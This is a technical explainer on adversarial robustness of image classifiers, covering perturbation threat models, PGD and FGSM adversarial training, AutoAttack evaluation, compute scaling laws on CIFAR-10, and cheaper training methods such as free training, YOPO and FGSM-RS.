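# Adversarial robustness of neural networks under limited compute and retraining budgets

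## What perturbation attacks and adversarial training are

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model get that input wrong. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values, and changing them slightly can turn a correct "horse" label into "dog" while the picture looks much the same to a person. Ordinary training gives essentially no protection. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that compares defended image classifiers, the one undefended network labels 94.78% of test images correctly when they are unaltered and 0.0% when an attacker can adjust the pixels slightly.

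Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. It runs an attack on the network during training and fits the weights to the perturbed images. The resulting network is much harder to fool, but the attack has to run again for every batch, which multiplies the compute needed for training. Versions that need less compute vary widely in how much of that robustness they keep.

### The attacker and the bound

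A robustness figure is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The white-box assumption is the cautious choice because a network that resists white-box attacks does not depend on its weights staying secret.

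The standard limit on the attacker is a perturbation bound, written ε, on the size of the change δ, which is commonly measured with either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. Software usually rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so a bound of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to 8 levels out of 255, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The usual ℓ2 bound on small images is 0.5, which allows the attacker to shift one value by half its range or make smaller changes to many values.

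Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each image has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 bound, so the ℓ∞ attacker is generally harder to resist. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries and found results consistent with this, with 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 76.4% under ℓ2 attack, though the two groups contain different models.

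The bound is a rough proxy for whether a person would still give the image its original label. At 8/255, a person usually would, but not always. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under attack and had three people and GPT-4 label them. They classed 727 as invalid because the perturbation had either made the object unrecognisable or added something of another class. Average human accuracy is about 90%, even if people are credited with every image the network got right. This figure is rough because the three people were members of the research team, but 100% is probably the wrong target for this test.

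### The objective, and two ways to attack

Adversarial training has a compact mathematical statement:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is the network, θ its weights, *x* an image, *y* its correct label, 𝒟 the distribution that images and labels come from, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The goal is to choose the weights that minimise the average loss when an attacker makes whichever allowed change to each image raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, and the inner maximisation is the attack. Solving the maximisation exactly is infeasible for networks of practical size, so every training method approximates it, and most of the compute goes into the quality of that approximation.

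The cheapest standard approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the signs of these entries and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, this would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack, and it would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This also explains why tiny changes can raise the loss so much, since the effects of three thousand of them add up.

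Real losses bend, and the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide a few levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues brought to adversarial training in 2017, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The starting point δ⁰ is a random change inside the bound, α is the step size, and "proj" pulls the result back inside the bound whenever a step leaves it. (The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, so the attack increases the loss.) For an ℓ∞ bound, the projection clips each value to the allowed range. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of α = 2/255, a setting known as PGD-10. If the random start moves a red value from 120 to 123 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the next steps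 take it to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the next step lowers the value instead. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot make that correction. Training on single-step attacks sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

### One training step, with and without an attack

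A forward pass runs a batch of images through the network to compute its predictions and the loss. A backward pass computes gradients from that loss. Ordinary training uses one of each per step, and nearly all of the extra compute in adversarial training comes from repeating these two passes.

| | Ordinary step | Adversarial step with PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Load | a batch of images and labels | the same |
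| Start the attack | – | add a random change within ε to each image |
| Attack | – | ten times: forward pass, backward pass to the pixels, move each value by α, clip |
| Compute the loss | forward pass on the original images | forward pass on the perturbed images |
| Find the weight gradients | backward pass to the weights | backward pass to the weights |
| Update | the optimiser changes the weights | the same |
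| Total | 1 forward, 1 backward | 11 forward, 11 backward |

The weights stay fixed throughout the attack, and the training step discards the perturbed images after using them. If the training attack is plain FGSM, the right-hand column falls to two forward and two backward passes. Passes differ in how much computation they need, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one of their PGD-10 steps takes about nine times the arithmetic of an ordinary step.

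Their recipe also replaces the plain loss with TRADES, which combines the loss on the clean image with a penalty for the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions. A coefficient β weights the penalty and so controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack.

### Datasets and networks

Two other datasets appear repeatedly alongside CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, so each class has only a tenth as many examples. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of the large ImageNet collection, with 200 classes and images of 64×64 pixels.

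ResNet-18 is the usual small network. It has 18 layers, about 11 million parameters, and shortcut connections that carry each block's input past the block. A WideResNet follows the same design with many more channels per layer. The two numbers in its name are its depth and widening factor, so WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, each ten times the basic width. The WideResNets in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments range from 6 million to 366 million parameters.

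### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a named attack within a stated bound, and it depends a good deal on the attack. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and measured 82.4% clean accuracy. The same network's robust accuracy was 55.1% under PGD-10 and 50.5% under AutoAttack.

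AutoAttack is the standard yardstick. Croce and Hein assembled it in 2020 from four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it (or can get away with tuning it badly), and an image counts as robust only if the network survives all four. The components, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them, are:

- Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
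- a targeted Auto-PGD, which pushes towards particular wrong classes and uses a loss that rescaling the network's outputs cannot distort
- a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square patches and needs no gradients

The mixture guards against gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead an attack and make a weak network look strong. On networks without masking, the last two attacks often add little. In the experiments of *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), they broke nothing that the two Auto-PGD attacks had not already broken.

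An AutoAttack figure is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack can lower it but never raise it. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for accuracy under the best reported attack. The two columns agree for most entries, but for one network with an unusual activation function, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators ran the attacks with more restarts. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, excludes three kinds of defence: networks whose input gradients are zero, networks with random outputs, and networks that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Such defences often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust.

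Robustness also lowers clean accuracy, a loss that tends to be left implicit in papers. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 the loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact architecture matches.

### Weight averaging

One inexpensive addition appears in nearly every strong recipe. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and after each update moves it a little towards the current ones:

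$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

This is an exponential moving average, or EMA. Training proceeds as before, and the averaged copy becomes the final model. With τ = 0.9995, the value Pan and Yao use, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five passes through CIFAR-10 at their batch size. Their PGD-trained ResNet-18 scores 44.3% under AutoAttack in the row without the averaging label and 50.5% in the row with it, while clean accuracy is three points lower in the second row. Averaging clearly adds little training time (1%) or memory (0.09 GB), but the six-point gain is less certain because the paper describes every method as using averaging, which leaves it unclear how the first row differs.

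### The current record

Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 ranked first on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard at 8/255 on 2 April 2026, with 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy, 93.68% clean accuracy and 366 million parameters. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. The network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without an attack, and the attack adds 1,997 more. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 is far lower, at 42.66%.

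Two higher CIFAR-10 figures have been reported. The same WideResNet reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack when the MeanSparse operator is added after training, and Bunzel ranks it first on that basis. An attack adapted to the operator lowers this to 73.10%, below the plain network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. That model was not on the leaderboard in April, so 73.71% is the best listed result, though probably slightly below the best published one.

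The record network trained on 300 million generated images in addition to the real ones. Pan and Yao's ResNet-18 reached 50.5% with only the standard training set and about one thirty-third as many parameters. Most people who need a robust model work with datasets and networks much closer in size to Pan and Yao's.

### Three kinds of shortage

Computation is the most obvious one. A university group with a single GPU can easily run PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao report just under two hours for 100 passes through the data, against 32 minutes for a single-step method. The record run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That would take about four weeks on one top-end data-centre GPU running constantly at its rated maximum, the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume in their estimates. Real training runs well below that speed, so it would take longer. The group could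 complete one such run at most, and couldn't repeat it if the settings were wrong.

Training for longer can make up for a slow graphics card, but not for one with too little memory. A small company might want to harden a pretrained vision model with several hundred million parameters on one 24 GB card. During training, the card has to hold the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's running statistics and each layer's intermediate results at the same time. If these do not fit, the run fails on its first step.

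The last limit is on how often a model can be retrained. For example, a hospital supplier might need fresh approval every time it changes its image classifier's weights. If someone finds a new attack eight months after release, the supplier may have plenty of GPUs but only one update slot before the next review and a few hundred examples of the attack to train on. The update also must not reduce the accuracy that the regulator has already approved.

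## Setting the budget for model size, data and compute

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to estimate how much compute an adversarial training run will need. Deciding how to allocate a fixed amount of compute is harder, because the same number of operations can train a large network briefly or a small one for a long time, and the results can differ by several points of robust accuracy.

### Counting passes

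Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 100 epochs (complete passes through the data) with a batch size of 128 takes about 39,100 updates, or 391 per epoch. Each update uses one forward and one backward pass in ordinary training, two of each in FGSM training, and eleven of each in PGD-10 training.

Counting forward-backward pairs overstates the compute used by the attack. A normal backward pass computes gradients for each layer's inputs and weights, and each of these two sets takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The attack changes only the pixels, so it can skip the weight gradients. An ordinary update therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, while each attack step takes about as much as two.

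| Training method | Forward-backward pairs in the run | Cost per update, in forward passes | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39,100 | 3 | 1 |
| FGSM | 78,200 | 5 | 1.7 |
| PGD-3 | 156,400 | 9 | 3 |
| PGD-10, plain loss | 430,100 | 23 | 7.7 |
| PGD-10, TRADES loss | 430,100, plus extra passes on clean images | 27 | 9 |

The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' count for their own recipe. The ten attack steps take 20 units, and the clean outputs that the attack compares against take 1. The TRADES loss adds 6 for two forward passes and a double-sized backward pass. Code that computes the weight gradients during the attack and discards them wastes another 10 units.

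Measured time also differs from these estimates. Pan and Yao's PGD run took a little under four times as long as their single-step run, compared with the 4.6 times estimated from the table. Loading images, updating weights and checking progress take the same time whatever the attack, which reduces the ratio, and some operations use a GPU more efficiently than others. Pan and Yao reimplemented every method in one codebase, so their times are comparable with each other, but times from separate papers usually aren't. The safest way to estimate training time on a particular machine is to time a hundred updates and scale up to the full run. At 0.18 seconds each, 39,100 updates take just under two hours.

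### From parameters and images to hours

For comparing different networks, the useful unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Bartoldson and colleagues use this approximation for WideResNets:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images the network processes, counting repeats, so 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 give *D* = 5 million. The error never exceeded 1% in more than 9,000 measurements from the training runs.

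The equivalent constant for ordinary training of language models is 6. The attack accounts for a factor of nine in the difference, and most of the rest comes from convolutions, which apply each weight at many positions in the image. Dividing 7822 by 27 gives about 290 operations per parameter in a forward pass, or roughly 145 uses of each weight, where a use is one multiplication and one addition. The constant therefore changes with the architecture and the image size. A vision transformer that cuts a 32×32 image into 2×2 patches uses most weights 256 times, which puts its constant near 14,000. For other networks, a FLOP counter can measure one forward pass, and multiplying that count by the relevant multiple in the table gives the training compute.

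For example, a WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters, so 100 epochs take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The hardware estimates in the same paper imply that a top-end data-centre GPU performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run takes an hour at that speed and about three hours at a third of it, which is a more realistic assumption.

### What more compute bought in 2023

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the size of the WideResNet, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10) and the training length (100 epochs, or 400 with weight averaging). Some runs also used one million generated images. The team then divided the range of compute into 19 bins, took the model with the best AutoAttack accuracy in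 each bin, and fitted a curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,\alpha}, \qquad C = 50.86,\; \alpha = 0.01$$

The value of *C* seems to be for compute measured in trillions of operations, judging by the accuracies it has to produce. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or 1.023, which lifts 60% to about 61.4%. The published exponent has only two decimal places, so the gain from the unrounded exponent could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points. The fit is also fairly loose (R² = 0.76) and has no confidence intervals.

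Electricity use grew as compute to the power of 0.95, so ten times the compute used about nine times the electricity. The team estimated electricity use by sampling each GPU's power draw, multiplying it by the training time, and adding 58% for cooling and other data-centre overheads. They assumed that each kilowatt-hour cost $0.12 and produced 566 grams of CO₂.

Training a WideResNet-76-10, for example, takes more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs. If each card draws 300 watts, the run uses about 730 kWh of electricity, which costs about $87 and emits about 410 kg of CO₂. For a single run, GPU time is a much bigger obstacle than the electricity bill, but a search over dozens of settings multiplies both.

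The researchers also used the 320 models in a way that takes less compute and may be more helpful for planning. They trained a small regression model on 70% of the configurations to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the settings alone, and it predicted the remaining 30% well. The settings that mattered most were whether the run used generated data, the loss and the number of parameters.

### A formula for the loss

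Bartoldson and colleagues asked a more detailed question in 2024. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and used seven versions of the image generators so that they could vary data quality as well. In these runs the network saw nearly every image only once. They fitted the test loss with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

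The first term is the loss that comes from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from too little data. *E′* is what remains when both are unlimited. Data quality enters through FID (Fréchet inception distance), a score for how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better:

$$B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

Here ϵ is a fitted exponent and has nothing to do with the perturbation bound. The fitted values are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, *E* = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ϵ = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Minimising the loss for a fixed product *ND* gives the compute-optimal split:

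$$N^* = G\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{7822}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Since α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to a half. With ten times the compute, the network and the number of images should each be about three times larger. Poor data favors a larger model, because more bad images add little. With images from the worst generator (FID 35.54), a simpler fit gives exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data.

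### One allocation, worked through

Suppose a group has 10¹⁹ FLOPs and images from the best generator in the study, with an FID of 1.65. Then *B′* is 7.53, *E′* is 0.561 and *G* is 0.85. The formulas give *N\** ≈ 21 million parameters and *D\** ≈ 61 million images. The predicted loss is 0.80, made up of 0.117 from model size, 0.122 from data and 0.561 that scaling cannot remove. The paper converts loss to accuracy with the linear formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 *L*, which gives 66%. That figure is for a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack accuracy tends to be about one point lower.

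The same calculation at other levels of compute gives:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Training images | Predicted accuracy under 40-step PGD | Time on one GPU at a third of its rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 7 million | 19 million | 60% | 2 hours |
| 10¹⁹ | 21 million | 61 million | 66% | 21 hours |
| 10²⁰ | 65 million | 200 million | 70% | 9 days |
| 10²¹ | 200 million | 640 million | 73% | 3 months |

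Choosing the wrong model size lowers accuracy. If the group used its 10¹⁹ FLOPs on a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, it would have enough compute for only 4.8 million images, and the predicted accuracy would fall from 66% to 62.5%.

The network in the study closest to the second row is a WideResNet-82-4, with 20 million parameters. In their strongest runs, Bartoldson and colleagues mostly mixed one real image with every seven generated ones. At that ratio, a run on 64 million images uses 56 million generated images and makes 160 passes through the real CIFAR-10 images. With their batch size of 2,048, the run takes about 31,000 updates. Storing the generated images uncompressed requires around 170 GB.

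The last two rows of the table are less certain because they go beyond the 100 million images in the fitted runs. The 10¹⁹ allocation is also less certain because the main fit excludes networks under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, which did worse than the formula predicted, and this allocation is in that range. A second fit that includes those runs gives almost the same split, but I would still treat 66% as slightly optimistic for a small network.

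### A smaller network trained for longer

For the same compute as the previous record run, the formulas gave a much smaller network than that run's WideResNet-70-16. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network, and each prediction took less than a third of the arithmetic. The run behind the current 73.71% record used 500 million training images (some of them repeats) and about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

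Training a network smaller than the compute-optimal size can also make sense. The paper estimates that a network half the optimal size reaches the same loss with about 10% more training compute, because it needs roughly 2.2 times as many images but uses half as much compute on each. The smaller network also halves the memory needed for the weights and the compute needed for each prediction. This makes it worthwhile for almost anyone who plans to deploy the model, provided that enough distinct images are available and the network isn't so small that it underfits.

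### The ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters and perfect data, only *E* = 0.48 remains, which corresponds to 90% accuracy on the straight line. With the best generator in the study, the limit is about 84%. A more complicated version of the formula gives *E* = 0.52, which would lower the 90% to 87%. These are long extrapolations from networks that scored in the 60s and low 70s, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

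The human average of about 90% gives some independent support. Removing the invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The comparison favours people because the attack optimised the images to fool the network, not the human participants.

Scaling alone won't close the gap with human performance. By the paper's estimate, that would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs.

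### Why the two studies sound so different

Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOPs adds about four points in the 2024 formula and 1.4 in the 2023 curve. The gains differ mainly because Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million generated images for the 2023 curve, so their longer runs trained repeatedly on the same images. Their curve mostly describes the gain from extra compute when data is scarce, and they note that the runs with generated data scaled better.

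Taken literally, the 2023 curve implies that going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times more compute. The older 70.69% record used the same WideResNet-70-16 as the largest runs in the 2023 study and only about five times their compute, but it had 50 million images from a better generator.

The 2023 study also failed to reproduce its baseline. A published recipe with a reported AutoAttack accuracy of 63.58% reached only 59.92%, despite checks of the code, architecture and settings. This 3.7-point shortfall is larger than the gain the study's own curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. A budget based on a published result should allow for a similar shortfall and at least one repeat run.

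Prach and Lampert (2024) separated data from compute more cleanly in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total compute constant. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which the network's construction guarantees a correct answer within an ℓ2 bound of 36/255. More compute on the same data helped much less, and the benefit leveled off. Their networks and bound differ from the setting above, so the five-point figure doesn't carry over, but the pattern agrees with the explanation from data.

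They also suggest that robustness needs so many examples because many of the signals an ordinary classifier uses are weak enough for an attacker to overwrite. A robust network has to learn from stronger signals, which generalise less easily. When they removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, only about 2% of the variance was left, yet a standard network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% clean accuracy.

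### Results since 2024

The most direct recent check comes from Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, who collect CIFAR-10 results for different amounts of generated data:

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 200 | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% |
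| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 63.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 (vision transformer) | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |

For the fourth row, the 2024 formula predicts about 67% under AutoAttack, very close to the measured value. Doubling the training length on the same million images added only 0.6 points, where the formula would give about 1.7 for new images. Repeated images still help, but apparently about a third as much. (Choosing which generated images to keep is a separate way to save compute.)

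Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to match the internal features of the diffusion model that generated the images. This raised the ViT-B/2 to 72.03%. On one million images, a 400-epoch run with feature matching reached 64.09%, slightly above the 800-epoch run without it. They suspect that image quality may not be the main reason generated data works, which would weaken the role of FID in the 2024 formula, but they did not test this.

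On ImageNet, the usual bound is 4/255 and training attacks use fewer steps. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three PGD steps instead of ten to save computation, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) trained its transformers and ConvNeXt with three-step PGD for 300 epochs. Three steps reduce the multiple from 7.7 to 3, but 300 epochs over ImageNet's 1.28 million images still require processing 384 million images, each far larger than one from CIFAR-10.

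More data also helps when training starts from pretrained networks. Huang and colleagues added four million generated images, which raised a ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.40% to 54.34%. Also matching the diffusion features raised it to 56.42%.

In the largest ImageNet result, which is older, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*) trained a one-billion-parameter transformer on a dataset of about one billion images and reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. They limited the compute by training mostly on small images. The run used 5.12 billion training samples at 84×84 pixels, followed by only 45 million at 224×224 or larger, with two or three attack steps. At 84×84 the transformer processes 36 patches per image instead of 256, so each image takes about a seventh of the compute. By a rough count, the whole run took about 3 ×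 10²¹ FLOPs, only about twice as many as the CIFAR-10 record run.

A larger network may also need a stronger training attack. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that its largest model reached only 43.78% on ImageNet at first, and 47.60% after retraining with a two-step attack. A plan that puts the whole budget into parameters and leaves only one attack step can therefore waste some of those parameters.

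*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict the emphasis on data. It compared 36 vision models and found that ten times the data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, while ten times the model size reduced it by 13.4%. But its tests used black-box changes such as random noise, masks and shifts in style, and the models were trained with many different methods, so it provides little evidence about how to divide compute within an adversarial training run.

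Larger language models appear to need less compute for adversarial training relative to pretraining. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed adversarial training of spam classifiers built on the Pythia family of language models. The target was to bring the success rate of GCG, a gradient-guided attack on the input text, below 10%. The compute needed grew with model size *N* as *N*^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. No model reached the target when trained with a weaker attack that used random tokens.

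## Making the training attack cheaper

A PGD-10 update takes as much arithmetic as 23 forward passes, and the attack accounts for 20 of them, so any large reduction has to come from the attack. Some methods share a backward pass between the attack and the weight update. Others run most of the attack through a single layer, take one step from a better starting point, or skip layers whose values have barely changed. One recent method replaces the attack with a penalty that needs no pixel gradients.

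The main ideas date from 2019 to 2022, and the original papers still explain them best. Their accuracy figures are less useful because the papers used different networks, attacks and hardware. The evidence for how the methods rank today comes from later comparisons, above all the one by Pan and Yao.

### Sharing one backward pass

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) introduced free adversarial training, which computes the weight and pixel gradients in the same backward pass instead of in separate passes, as PGD training does. An ordinary backward pass doesn't compute pixel gradients, but extending it by one layer does so with very little extra arithmetic.

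The method keeps a perturbation δ for the current batch and processes that batch *m* times in a row. Each of these replays does the following, with η as the learning rate:

$$(g_\delta,\, g_\theta) = \nabla_{\delta,\theta}\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_\delta),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_\theta$$

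Each replay updates the weights and takes about 3 units of compute, the same as an ordinary training step. PGD-7 takes 17 units per weight update. To keep total compute constant, the run makes only 1/*m* as many passes through the dataset.

The attack is approximate because each step uses a gradient computed with the weights from before the latest update. The perturbation also carries over from one batch to the next, where it serves only as an arbitrary starting point because it was computed for different images. Storing the perturbation for 128 CIFAR-10 images takes about 1.6 MB.

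The number of replays, *m*, substantially affects both clean and robust accuracy. With *m* = 2, the CIFAR-10 network in the original paper had 91.5% clean accuracy but only 33.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. With *m* = 8 it had 86.0% and 46.3%, and with *m* = 10 both were slightly lower. Training took around 13 hours each time. On CIFAR-100, robustness also peaked at eight replays. The attack is weak if there are too few replays, but adding too many means the network is trained on each image on too few separate occasions.

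Researchers still use the method, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained all its robust models with it. But in Pan and Yao's tests, the method reached only 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about six points below PGD training with weight averaging.

### Attacking through the first layer

YOPO, introduced in *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), relies on the fact that a change to the pixels can affect the rest of the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is a product of two parts:

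$$\nabla_\delta L = J_0^{\top} p, \qquad p = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1}$$

Here $z_1$ is the first layer's output and $J_0$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. Computing $p$ requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network. Multiplying by $J_0^{\top}$ involves only the first layer, which accounts for roughly 0.3% of the arithmetic in a ResNet-18 on 32×32 images.

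YOPO therefore computes *p* once, holds it fixed, and updates the perturbation several times using only the first layer. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) describes YOPO-*m*-*n* as *m* full backward passes, each followed by *n* first-layer updates. YOPO-3-5 makes 15 updates with three full passes, whereas the PGD baseline in the original YOPO paper used seven full passes for seven updates. The 2020 paper also proves that this kind of training converges under certain assumptions, by treating the frozen gradients as slightly inaccurate gradients.

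The five low-compute updates in each group may do little more than one larger update would. If the first layer is a plain convolution, it is linear, so $J_0$ does not depend on δ. Because *p* is also frozen, all five updates then move each pixel value in the same direction. At the paper's step size of 2/255, they amount to a single step of 10/255, apart from clipping. The updates can differ in direction only if the "first layer" includes a nonlinear operation.

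After 299 minutes of training on CIFAR-10, YOPO-3-5 reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 43.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The paper describes this as a slight drop in robustness for a larger speed-up. Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include YOPO, so it is harder to compare with newer methods.

### One step from a random start

Free training takes full-size FGSM steps and produces networks that resist PGD, but plain FGSM training had a reputation for producing networks that don't. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, attributed the difference to the starting point. Free training starts each batch from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, whereas plain FGSM starts from zero. The leftover perturbation was made for other images and is unlikely to be a good guess, so they suspected that any nonzero start would work.

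Their method, usually called FGSM-RS, draws a random change for every pixel value, takes one gradient step from there and clips the result:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta_0), y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Suppose a red value is 120, the bound is 8/255 and the step size α is 10/255. The random start is +3/255, which moves the value to 123. The gradient is positive, so the step adds 10/255, for a total change of +13/255. That is outside the bound, so clipping reduces it to +8/255, and the network trains on a red value of 128. If the random start had been −6/255, the same step would have ended at +4/255, and clipping would have changed nothing.

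With this step size, a value whose gradient is positive can end anywhere from +2/255 to +8/255. It ends exactly at the bound 62.5% of the time, and the average change is about 6.9/255. The remaining spread seems to be important, as the paper's CIFAR-10 results show:

| Start | Step size | Final change if the gradient is positive | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
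| Zero | 8/255 | always +8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | varies | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 0 to +8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | +2/255 to +8/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | always +8/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In both failed runs, the training attack changed every input value by exactly ±8/255, except for the rare value with a zero gradient. A random start doesn't help if the step is large enough to push every value to the bound.

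The method stores nothing from one batch to the next and takes the same compute as plain FGSM training. Wong and colleagues combined it with a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic, which also speed up ordinary training, and trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Free training took ten hours to reach the same level. On ImageNet, at a bound of 2/255, they reached 43% in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training.

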